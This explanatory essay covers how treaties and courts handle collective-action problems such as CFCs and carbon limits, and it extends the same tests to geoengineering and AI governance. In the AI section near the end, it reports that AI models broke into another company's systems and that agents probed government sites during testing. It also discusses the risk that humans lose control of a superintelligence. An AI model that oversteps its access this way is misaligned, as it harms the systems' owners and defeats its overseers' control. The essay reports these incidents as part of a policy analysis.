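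A treaty's terms can get weaker as more countries join. If every country has to consent, the least willing can insist on weak limits. Barrett writes that negotiators diluted Kyoto to win members. In the example, a universal treaty that cut emissions by only 20% would remove 8 units a year, fewer than the coalition would. A weaker treaty can still be worthwhile, because small cuts by everyone can cost less than deep cuts by a few. Majority voting can limit the dilution, but countries have to consent to the voting rule first.

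The concentration of power is a more serious objection. Esty, who wants stronger global institutions, accepts that voters cannot remove the people who run them. Countries also disagree about values more than citizens of one country do, and they have fewer places to work out a compromise. If a worldwide rule is mistaken, no country is free to try an alternative and show that it works. This matters most for broad bans on useful activities, where the harm from a mistake could go unnoticed for decades.

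Esty replies that global bodies should publish their information, let the public take part, submit their decisions to review and have a narrow mandate. He thinks that local projects in dozens of countries, though worthwhile, distracted the UN Environment Programme from global problems. He would leave such projects to national governments and replace the programme with a small organisation focused on problems that cross borders. A narrow mandate needs protection because institutions tend to take on new tasks, which Sandler calls mission creep. The ozone treaty has such protection because its members cannot extend it to a new chemical by vote alone.

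A sunset clause ends a rule unless members renew it, which gives them a chance to correct a mistake. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But a company might not build a factory to make a substitute for a banned chemical if the ban could lapse before the factory pays for itself. And if renewal requires consensus, one country can end the rule for everyone. Members could instead let the rule continue unless a majority votes to end it, which is safer for investors but makes a bad rule harder to remove.

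Most environmental treaties also let members leave after giving notice, often a year in advance. This right makes joining less risky and protects countries from a body that exceeds its mandate. For a summation good, the loss is limited to the departing country's share and any harmful activity that moves there, but for a weakest-link good, one departure can undo every other country's work. Long notice periods and trade restrictions on countries that leave would reduce that danger, but the harsher they are, the more they weaken the right to leave.

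### A CFC ban and a carbon limit

In 1974 a worldwide ban on every use of CFCs would probably have failed the balance test, because Rowland and Molina's theory was new and refrigerator makers had no good substitute. A ban on most spray cans would have passed, because people could easily do without them. By the early 1990s, scientists had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and companies had replacements for most uses.

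A ban on nearly all uses then met all three tests. It could avert most of the harm, and no smaller group of countries could reliably have done so. American action alone would have made almost no difference by 2100. Even a coalition of every country except India and China might have failed. Stopping the main CFCs from building up required a cut of about 85%, and those two countries could have used up the remaining 15% with less than a third of what the treaty allowed them. Countries without CFC factories gave up little by joining, and their membership kept producers from moving there. The benefits well exceeded the costs, and the fund and the extra time reduced the burden on poor countries.

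A carbon limit is harder to judge because it could take many forms. Requiring every country to cut emissions by the same percentage at once would help, but it would fail the other two tests. The hundred lowest-emitting countries produce only about 3% of the world's total, and many of their people still lack electricity.

For the next decade, a group of large emitters could be enough. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put the cut needed by 2035 to stay on course for 2°C at 35% below the 2019 level. China, the United States and India produce about 53% of fossil carbon dioxide. Suppose that these three countries have a similar share of all greenhouse gases, that the world needs a 35% cut from today's level, that 15% of the three countries' cuts leak and that emissions elsewhere would otherwise stay level. The three would then have to cut their own emissions by:

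35 ÷ (53 × 0.85) = 78%

A group that produced 80% of emissions would have to cut by about 51% at the same leakage rate. Under the necessity test, it is therefore better to start with a larger group of major emitters, which would share the cuts more widely without waiting for every country to join. No group short of all countries is enough in the long run, because warming continues until the world's emissions are close to zero. Pauw and colleagues likewise conclude that industrial countries could not prevent dangerous warming alone, however ambitious their cuts.

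Whether the burden is justified depends on how strict the limit is. At the conventional social cost of $149 a tonne, the world as a whole gains from cuts that cost $80 a tonne but not from cuts that cost $400. The $400 cuts would be worth making if the damage were closer to Bilal and Känzig's estimate of $1,207. Because the estimates are so far apart, a limit should tighten in steps, as the ozone treaty's did, so that governments can respond to better evidence and cheaper technology.

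A proportionate carbon agreement would bind large emitters first and pay the poorer ones for cuts they can't reasonably afford. Small and poor countries would accept limits later, but early enough to keep heavy industry from moving there to escape the rules. If a large emitter refused to join, as it legally could, a tariff on its carbon-heavy exports might be proportionate, but the same tariff on a poor country with negligible emissions would do more harm than good.

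## Decide what a country owes while others do not act

Governments may take decades to negotiate a proportionate carbon agreement, and some large emitters may never join. Until then, each country has to decide what it owes. Governments that would rather do little often use the futility argument:

1. A country has a duty to cut its emissions only if the cut would prevent some harm.
2. Our share of the world's emissions is so small that our cut would prevent no harm.
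3. So we have no duty to cut our emissions.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But governments give different reasons for claiming that their cut would prevent no harm. Some point out that growth elsewhere will outweigh it, but the world is still better off with the cut, as with New Zealand and India. A cut would prevent no harm if all of it leaked, but leakage is rarely complete. Most often, governments mean that the effect would be too small for anyone to notice, and philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether such effects matter.

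### Harms too small to notice

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagines 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answers that taking one bean does a hundredth of the harm of taking a bowl, so a bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 people does as much harm as if he had taken one person's whole lunch.

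Derek Parfit describes a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit thinks an effect can be a harm even if the victim cannot perceive it, in which case a small cut can prevent harm. For people who doubt this, he adds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. On that view, a country can have a duty to cut even if its own cut would prevent no harm.

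Walter Sinnott-Armstrong disagrees, at least about individuals. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he imagines driving a car that uses a lot of fuel, just for fun. He considers many moral principles and finds no plausible one that forbids the drive. He argues that global warming will happen with or without the drive, that the driver means no harm, and that nobody could trace any flood or heatwave to the drive.

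Other philosophers reply that an act can be wrong because of the harm it risks. In Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, so only every 25th purchase triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know how many others have bought one has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, an average of one chicken per purchase. John Broome applies this reasoning to climate change in *Climate Matters* (2012). He estimates that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country take more than six months of healthy life from other people.

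Julia Nefsky objects that some collective harms have no such trigger, because each act changes the situation too slightly to leave anyone worse off. But in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help bring about a result that would have happened without it, as long as the result could still have failed for lack of such acts. For example, another signature helps a petition while it could either succeed or fail, but not once the outcome is certain.

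Nefsky's account rarely excuses a country from acting, even one that is sure others never will. Warming of 2.5°C does less damage than 2.7°C, so there is nearly always some better result that the country could help to bring about. The account would excuse such a country if climate change could only be prevented completely or not at all.

### What changes when a state is acting

The puzzle about the Sunday drive arises because one person emits so little, but even a small state emits much more. At the conventional social cost of $149 a tonne, New Zealand's 31.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year do about $4.8 billion of damage worldwide. Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) estimated that every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100 if the world warmed by about 4°C. At that rate, one year of New Zealand's emissions would cause about 7,200 deaths.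 Bressler's rate for a future with much lower emissions is roughly half as high, and both rates are very uncertain. Still, New Zealand's emissions can do great harm even if their effect on the world's temperature is too small to measure, because the warming affects billions of people.

Kagan's and Broome's argument is therefore stronger for states than for individuals. If climate damage came in jumps, one for every million tonnes, a single driver would almost certainly not trigger one, but New Zealand would trigger about 32 a year. Over so many tonnes, the harm per tonne will be close to the average, so the argument doesn't have to rely on a small chance of causing great harm. Glover's and Parfit's arguments matter most for the smallest emitters, such as Monaco.

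Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about individuals does not apply to governments. He thinks that governments have a duty to reduce emissions, and that a citizen's main duty is to press them to do it. A driver can reasonably say that the problem needs laws, but a government can't leave it to a higher authority, because none makes laws for states.

There are also differences that limit what a state owes. A government spends its citizens' money and has special duties to them, so it doesn't have to make every cut that would benefit the world. States also bargain with one another. Michael Hoel showed in *Global environmental problems* (1991) that a country that cuts before negotiations begin may weaken its bargaining position, and that world emissions can be higher as a result. Before the 2009 Copenhagen conference, the European Union reduced this risk by promising to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020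 whatever others did, and by 30% if other rich countries made comparable promises. They didn't, but the EU still met the 20% target.

### How courts have answered the futility argument

In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts, which was losing coastal land to the rising sea, challenged the refusal together with other states and groups. The agency argued that American cars contributed too little to the state's losses for a court to hear the case, and that growth in China and India would probably offset any reduction. The US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The majority noted that American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and that cutting them would slow the growth of global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere". It added that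 governments rarely solve a large problem all at once, so most regulatory decisions would escape review if nobody could challenge a decision because it concerned only a small step.

This part of the ruling settled only whether Massachusetts could sue. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, thought the link between new American cars and the state's coastline was too speculative to let it sue. The majority relied on the Clean Air Act to decide whether the agency had to act. The act requires the agency to limit a pollutant from new vehicles once it judges that the pollutant contributes to dangerous air pollution. The agency had also argued that acting alone might make it harder for the president to persuade developing countries to cut emissions. The majority held that the act did not allow the agency to refuse for that reason.

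In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), a case brought by an environmental foundation, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut Dutch emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government was relying on an EU-wide target of 20% and argued, correctly, that the additional cut would have no measurable effect on global temperature. The difference, 5% of 1990 Dutch emissions, was about 11 million tonnes a year, so each year at the lower level would avoid roughly five millionths of a degree of warming.

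The appeal judges, whose decision the Supreme Court upheld, accepted that the Netherlands couldn't solve the problem alone, but held that it still had to do what it could alongside other states. Otherwise every state could excuse itself by pointing to the rest, and Urgenda could not bring all of them before a Dutch court. This is a good reason to reject the excuse, but it doesn't show that a small cut does any good. The Supreme Court addressed that point by holding that no reduction is negligible, because every tonne emitted uses up part of the remaining carbon budget. It based the government's duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Each country is responsible for its own share, as the case note *‘The “Strongest” Climate Ruling Yet’* puts it. Another commentary, *A New Classic in Climate Change Litigation*, considers the judgment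 significant because it shows how a court can determine one state's responsibility when many others contributed to the harm.

The government also warned of a "waterbed effect". If Dutch power stations emitted less, they would leave more permits in the EU carbon market for companies elsewhere. The appeal judges replied that nobody could assume other members would do less than the Netherlands. They dismissed the problem too quickly, because under a fixed cap companies can use permits that others do not need. But the EU had already agreed to start cancelling some surplus permits, and a government can buy and cancel permits itself. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

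Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life. In a 2021 order, *Neubauer and others v. Germany*, the German Constitutional Court held that Germany, which produces nearly 2% of the world's emissions, could not escape this duty by pointing to other countries' emissions. Because Germany couldn't stop climate change alone, it also had to seek international solutions. The judges reasoned that countries will make sacrifices only if they trust others to do the same, so Germany had to avoid giving others a reason to hold back.

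The judges objected to the timing of Germany's emissions cuts. They did not find that the targets were too weak to protect people from climate change. One estimate gave Germany a share of the global carbon budget proportional to its population, which allowed it to emit another 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. Its climate law would have left less than 1 billion of those tonnes for all the years after 2030, and later governments would have had to restrict people's freedom severely. Within months of the ruling, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65%.

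The European Court of Human Rights heard a similar case from an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who are at particular risk in heatwaves. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), it rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter. Switzerland could be held responsible if reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, even without proof that the women's situation would have been different had it acted. By 16 votes to one, the judges found that Switzerland had violated the women's right to private and family life, mainly because it had set no carbon budget and had missed its 2020 target. Judge Tim Eicke dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the convention too far. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament then declared that Switzerland was already doing enough.

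The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) extends this reasoning to every state, including poor ones, which must do what they can. Because the danger comes from the sum of all emissions, the duty to prevent harm can cover an activity that is insignificant by itself.

The small size of a state's contribution matters more when an injured state wants compensation. A breach of duty can be established without proof of damage, and an injured state can act against one wrongdoer without pursuing the others. But to receive money, it has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongdoer's breach and its own losses. The judges thought this was possible in principle and left it to be decided case by case.

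### The American repeal of the endangerment finding

After its defeat in 2007, the EPA determined in its 2009 endangerment finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the danger. It accepted that vehicles' share of world emissions, 4.3%, was smaller than it would usually require for a local pollutant, but reasoned that everyone who contributes to a shared problem must "do their part". EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (February 2026) rejected that reasoning, withdrew the finding and repealed all the agency's greenhouse gas limits for vehicles.

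Futility was one of three main grounds for the repeal. The agency's other two arguments are that "air pollution" in the Clean Air Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress would have to clearly authorise such an important policy and has not done so. The agency uses futility both to support its reading of the act and as a separate reason to repeal the limits even if the finding was lawful. It regards each ground as sufficient on its own, so judges could reject the futility argument and still uphold the repeal. The agency had also proposed relying on doubts about climate science, but dropped that ground.

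| Greenhouse gases from American road vehicles | Warming avoided by 2050 | Warming avoided by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| End completely | 0.013°C | 0.037°C |
| Fall by half, roughly what the latest limits aimed at for new vehicles | 0.007°C | 0.019°C |

The agency calls these effects trivial and points out that the global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025. It concludes that the vehicles do not "contribute" to dangerous air pollution.

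The agency's reasoning has the same flaw as the bandits'. The agency itself projects that the world will warm by another 1.28°C between 2027 and 2100. Thirty-five sources the size of America's vehicles would account for all of that warming, yet by the agency's reasoning none of them would contribute to it. The comparison with recent variation is also misleading, because natural ups and downs largely cancel out over time, while the warming from carbon dioxide lasts. The projections also leave out any effect that American limits would have on other countries' policies. In the 2007 case, a former head of the agency's vehicle pollution programme stated that American limits would produce technologies that other countries would gradually require.

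The agency's argument about cost is more serious. It says the limits impose trillions of dollars in costs, though it chose not to rely on its own cost-benefit analysis. By the older estimates, a degree of warming lowers world output by 1% to 3%. At that rate, avoiding 0.019°C would be worth about $20 billion to $60 billion a year in an economy of today's size. Much of that benefit would go to other countries, and most would come late in the century, so the limits might still cost more than they are worth, even though they would have an effect.

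The repeal took effect on 20 April. By then, states and health, environmental and industry groups had asked a federal appeals court in Washington to send the decision back to the agency, as Chemnick (2026) reports in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. In June, the parties were still waiting for a full schedule for their written arguments, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026).

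Much of the dispute concerns what the 2007 ruling decided. The agency reads it as holding only that greenhouse gases are air pollutants, and says that its futility finding differs from the policy arguments the Court rejected then. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) argues that the agency's position may conflict with the ruling, and adds that Congress never rejected the agency's authority and later passed laws that built on it. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) reports that analysts think the case is almost certain to reach the Supreme Court, whose membership has changed greatly since 2007. A ruling that Congress never gave the agency this power would settle who in the American government may act, but it wouldn't show that the United States owes nothing.

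### Fair shares and the slack left by others

If futility is no excuse, a country owes at least its own share of the effort, but it is less clear whether it owes more when others do less than theirs. Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that it does not. He treats helping others as a joint project in which each person must sacrifice as much as would be necessary if everyone took part, and no more. Otherwise, people who do their duty would also have to do the share of those who don't.

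Anja Karnein argues instead in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that those who act should also do the share of those who don't, and seek redress afterwards. Suppose two adults see two children drowning, and one adult walks away. If the other could easily save both children, it would be monstrous to save one and leave because one child was a fair share. The adult who stays has a complaint against the one who left, but the second child has done nothing to lose the claim to help.

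Suppose four equally rich states, A, B, C and D, each emit 25 units and together need to cut 40, so a fair share is 10 each. Cutting *q* units costs a state *q*²/2 billion dollars, and each unit they fall short by does $15 billion of damage. D refuses to cut anything.

| | Cut by each of A, B and C | Cost to each of them | Total cut | Damage from the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four do their share | 10 | $50 billion | 40 | None |
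| D refuses and the others give up | 0 | None | 0 | $600 billion |
| D refuses and the others do their share | 10 | $50 billion | 30 | $150 billion |
| D refuses and the others take up the slack | 13.3 | $89 billion | 40 | None |

If A, B and C give up because D won't cooperate, they save $150 billion between them and cause $450 billion of damage. If they do their fair shares, they prevent three-quarters of the harm, and Murphy would let them stop there. Doing D's share as well would cost them another $117 billion in total and prevent a further $150 billion of damage. The world would gain, but each of the three would pay 78% more than if D had done its part.

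Doing other states' shares for them can also encourage those states to refuse. Suppose D would suffer 40% of the damage and must do either its full share or nothing. If the others do only their own fair shares, D saves $50 billion by refusing but suffers $60 billion of damage, so it does better to cut. If D expects the others to do its share too, it can expect to save the $50 billion and suffer no damage. A, B and C might therefore do well to keep any such plan secret, or to make clear that D will pay for it later, for example through tariffs.

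They could also pay for cuts in D, if D agreed. D has not yet made any of its cheap cuts, so 10 units there would cost $50 billion. That is about $17 billion for each of the three, compared with $39 billion each for extra cuts at home. But paying D would reward it for refusing, and the next state asked to cut may hold out for payment too.

Murphy's principle is about helping people, and it fits climate change imperfectly because states also cause the harm. After cutting 10 units, A still emits 15. If those emissions wrong other people, A has a reason to reduce them further regardless of what D does. The limit on what a state owes is more convincing when the state has already cut its emissions close to zero, because anything more it did would be D's share of the work.

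Governments also disagree about what a fair share is. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, produces 13% of today's fossil emissions and has produced roughly a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels so far. If every government chooses the measure that gives it the smallest share, they can all claim to have done their fair share even though their combined efforts fall far short. A government that suspects its chosen measure favors it should therefore do more than that measure requires.

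The courts have mostly held countries to their own shares. The 25% cut in the Urgenda case was the bottom of the 25–40% range that climate scientists had given for rich countries as a group. But the International Court of Justice expects each state to use "all the means at its disposal", a standard based on what a state can do. A rich country that could easily do more might struggle to defend stopping at a fair share.

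### Duties to cut, negotiate, pay and not obstruct

A country that could show its own cuts were futile would still have other duties. The duty to cut depends more on results than those duties do, so it is weakest where increases elsewhere would offset most of a cut and strongest where a cut is cheap or prevents a lot of damage.

The duty to negotiate doesn't depend on how much a country emits. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with negligible emissions, led the campaign that persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask for the International Court of Justice's opinion. The court advised that states must make good-faith efforts towards collective action, though they need not conclude a treaty. In the example, D could reject the terms on offer, but it ought to say which it would accept. A country outside the climate treaties can meet its duty by cooperating as fully as a member would. Otherwise, it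 has to show that its policies meet its obligations in some other way. The United States has been in this position since it left the Paris Agreement in January.

The futility argument is especially weak against the duty to pay, because some payments help regardless of what other countries do. A sea wall protects a village even if no other government cuts its emissions. Paying does not excuse a rich country from making cuts, however, since the International Court of Justice advised that cooperation requires more than money and technology.

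The duty not to obstruct is usually the least demanding, and it applies even to a country with good reasons to stay out of an agreement. In October 2025, governments were due to vote at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, on charging ships for their emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The United States was entitled to vote against the plan, but punishing other countries for supporting it is much harder to justify. Obstruction can also be less direct, as when a country attracts factories from abroad by promising them weaker rules. The International Court of Justice advised that states should notify and consult one another when an activity, such as a change of policy on extracting fossil fuels, would significantly affect collective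 efforts. Early warning would at least give other governments time to adjust their own plans.

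## Apply the tests to AI and other powerful technologies

With greenhouse gases, the difficulty is getting enough countries to act. Some technologies create the opposite problem, because one country could use them to affect the whole world without other countries' agreement. The clearest case is solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most discussed method, aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it forms a haze of reflective droplets. Volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet in the same way. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 20 million tonnes of the gas in 1991, and the world cooled by about 0.5°C over the next year.

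### One country could cool the planet

*Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance* (Martin and Moore, 2025) cites an estimate that a spraying programme would cost about $36 billion over its first 15 years, or roughly $2.25 billion a year. At the estimate's price of $1,400 a tonne, that would pay for about 1.6 million tonnes a year, less than a tenth of what Pinatubo released, so the cooling would be modest. The paper also cites an estimate of tens of billions of dollars a year for a larger programme, and many governments could afford either one.

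Spraying could also change rainfall and damage the ozone layer. Suppose a hot country spends $10 billion a year on spraying, which spares it $50 billion of heat damage but costs the rest of the world $100 billion in failed harvests. The country gains $40 billion and the world as a whole loses $60 billion. Economists call this a free-driver problem. The country does too much because others bear the harm, unlike a free-rider, which does too little because others share the benefit. The cooling follows the best-shot rule, so if three countries would choose 0°C, 0.3°C and 1°C of cooling, all three get 1°C.

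Martin and Moore find that existing treaties and customary law would do little to stop a government that wanted to spray. The Regulatory Review's *It Only Takes One*, which summarises their article, explains that enforcement usually punishes a violation after it happens. A government facing deadly heat may risk sanctions rather than accept a certain catastrophe. Other governments might then see the spraying as a security threat and use force to stop it. Martin and Moore therefore want a treaty for this technology alone, with monitoring, collective decisions and a ban on acting alone. They suggest negotiating it under the Montreal Protocol or the UN climate convention. The Montreal Protocol now looks like the better choice, since the United States is about to leave the convention.

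But the government most tempted to spray has the least reason to ratify an amendment that would bind it. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) looks for precedents for a complete ban, which more than 490 academics have requested. It notes that the landmine treaty succeeded despite American opposition and influenced what the United States did abroad. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because a landmine treaty saves lives wherever governments obey it, while a spraying ban achieves nothing if the one government determined to spray stays out.

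Governments would at least have time to respond. The programme in the cheaper estimate needs 4,000 flights in its first year, which would be hard to hide, and the haze falls out of the air within a few years once spraying stops.

### The unilateralist's curse

Geoengineering could go wrong even if every government cared only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each follows its own judgment, somebody will take it more often than is best.

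Suppose that spraying would do more harm than good, and that each of ten capable governments has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one sprays is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

With 20 governments it is 64%. The government that acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth.

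Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which discourages acting alone against the judgment of the group. If six of the ten governments had to agree, the chance of the mistake would fall to about three in a million. But governments read the same studies and would often make the same errors, so voting would help less than this. Giving every government a veto creates the opposite problem. If spraying were the right choice and each of the ten had a 5% chance of wrongly blocking it, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them blocked it.

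*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that actors who understand the curse can largely escape it. A government that knows nine others have considered the same action and held back should become less confident that acting is right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting without general consent. The American spray-can ban of 1978 supports that view, since the United States acted alone and turned out to be right, but Americans bore most of the ban's cost and Congress could have reversed it. The case for conformity is strongest when an action is hard to undo and endangers people who never agreed to it.

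### Sort AI harms by whom they reach

In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, sorts products by whom they can hurt. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would usually leave the decision to them and the company. If it hurts people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, governments need a treaty. AI can cause all three kinds of harm.

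| Who is harmed | Example | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A chatbot leaks a customer's private data | The company and national regulators |
| Bystanders | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian, or a datacentre raises local electricity bills | Local and national governments |
| People in other countries | Criminals use AI to attack foreign banks, or a developer loses control of a very powerful AI | Several governments, perhaps all |

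*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the harms by severity instead. Individual and local harms include more than 1,000 incidents recorded in a public database. Catastrophic harms affect roughly a tenth of the world's people or more but allow recovery, while existential harms, such as human extinction, are permanent.

A harm can be severe and affect many countries without requiring a worldwide agreement. Chatbots may leak data in every country, but each government can protect its own people by regulating what companies sell there. AI-assisted attacks on banks cross borders, but each attack adds to the total damage, so every government that restrains criminals at home reduces it. One country or a coalition can therefore do much about either problem. The dispute about whether anything short of a worldwide rule would help is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly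 exceeds human ability across almost all tasks.

### Yudkowsky's argument that a ban must hold everywhere

The argument has five steps:

1. If AI keeps improving, it is liable to become superintelligent, either through new research or because AIs become good enough to design better ones.
2. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and a failed attempt would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the mistake.
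3. The danger is the same wherever the datacentre is. If such work were legal only in Iceland, it could still kill people everywhere.
4. When one researcher, company or country stops, others take its place.
5. Partial restraint therefore only postpones extinction, and a ban has to hold everywhere.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with climate change, where every coal-fired power station that campaigners prevent leaves the world slightly cooler. He writes that if governments shut down 5% of AI research, everyone would still die, a little later. He was writing after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He wrote partly to show that such attacks could not save anyone, because the industry would carry on without the people attacked.

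Yudkowsky in effect treats safety from superintelligence as a weakest-link public good, meaning that everyone is only as safe as the least careful developer makes them. He also thinks that if one developer holds back, others will do nearly all of the work it gives up. Each of his premises can be challenged.

Superintelligence may be far off, or may need discoveries that nobody is close to making. AIs that help design better AIs might also run short of chips or time for experiments before they got far. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody knows where the dangerous level lies and concludes that governments should draw the line early. That is sensible if the danger is real, but the threshold experiments with students suggest that such uncertainty also makes it harder to get everyone to stop.

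The premise about control matters most because the case for a total ban depends on how likely a failure is. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, far below the near-certainty Yudkowsky assumes. Developers may also learn to control stronger systems by practising on weaker ones. This year's evidence is mixed. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. OpenAI learned from the failure and tightened its safeguards, but its models had still done something dangerous that nobody wanted. Success in correcting weak systems can't settle whether Yudkowsky is right, because he argues that developers might not get a second chance with a superintelligence.

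His claim that location doesn't matter holds for an AI that can act through the internet and overpower any defence. Countries with AIs of similar strength might be able to contain it, but they would have to control their own systems, so this objection fails if he is right about control.

Yudkowsky cites the shortage of chips as evidence for the claim about replacement. Nvidia, the main supplier, sells every AI chip it can make, so if a government closed one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips. Yudkowsky also expects that Google would replace Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, if he tried to shut the laboratory down. OpenAI's behaviour suggests that companies have a little more freedom than that. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company paused training twice in three months. But smaller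 training runs continued during the August pause, and a temporary pause harms a company far less than closing. Even on Yudkowsky's account, replacement takes time, since he says that if a researcher died just before making a discovery, somebody else would make a similar one a few months later.

### When partial restraint reduces the risk

Simple arithmetic shows when the last step of the argument holds. Suppose that *n* projects are each trying to build a superintelligence, that each has the same independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that one failure is enough to kill everyone. The total risk is:

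1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Risk from each project | Five projects | Four projects | One project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 1% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 97% | 94% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

If each of the five projects carries a 10% risk, stopping one lowers the total risk of extinction from 41% to 34%. This removes about one-sixth of the total risk, close to the one-fifth we would get by adding the five risks together. With 8 billion people at risk, stopping one project would save more than 500 million lives on average. If each project carries a 90% risk, stopping one changes almost nothing, and even stopping four leaves a 90% chance of extinction.

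This explains much of the disagreement about how countries' efforts combine. When each project's risk is small, the risks nearly add up, so safety behaves like a summation good. But when each project is very likely to be fatal, safety behaves like a weakest-link good, and stopping projects helps little until the last one ends. People who share Hinton's estimate can therefore disagree with people who share Yudkowsky's about whether partial restraint helps much, even if both groups reason correctly.

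It matters just as much whether another project replaces the one that stopped. If a rival with the same 10% risk takes over, the total risk goes back to 41%. If there is only an even chance that the rival takes over, the total is about 38%. If the replacement is more careless, with a 20% risk, the total rises to 48%, which is higher than if the original project had continued.

The projects' risks are probably not independent, because developers use similar methods. In the extreme case, either every project is safe or every project is fatal. If the chance that they are fatal is 10%, the total risk is 10% whether there are five projects or one, so stopping four of them achieves nothing except delay.

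Yudkowsky adds that closing 5% of research would delay the danger by less than 5%, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people working in parallel. If the speed of progress grows with the square root of research effort, 95% of the researchers would progress about 97.5% as fast, and work that would have taken ten years would take about three months longer. With half of the researchers, it would take about four years longer. So his point about the 5% is sound if the danger is near-certain, but a much larger coalition might still gain enough time to matter.

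### How much time a national halt buys

If the leading country stops and the others carry on, the delay is at most the nearest rival's lag plus any time the rival loses from having fewer chips and less research to copy. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and 24 months of work away from the dangerous level. If it stops for good, the rival needs 8 + 24 = 32 months of work to reach that level, compared with 24 months for the United States if it continues.

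| Rival's speed after the halt | Months until the danger | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32 | 8 |
| Slows to two-thirds | 48 | 24 |
| Slows to half | 64 | 40 |
| Speeds up by a quarter | 25.6 | 1.6 |

The rival might slow down if it depended on American chips, or speed up if American researchers and investors moved there. A temporary halt achieves less, since a six-month halt can delay the danger by at most six months.

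A delay that nobody used would postpone the risk by a few months without reducing it. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, made a similar point when he asked "but then what?" about proposals to pause AI, though he was thinking mainly of energy policy. Governments could use the time to develop ways of testing and controlling AI, or to negotiate with the countries still building it. Eight months would be very little time for either, since the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning.

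### The American datacentre moratorium

In his essay, Yudkowsky recalls that supporters of a national ban on new datacentres asked for his opinion. He told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a datacentre in another country. They later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his words may have had some influence.

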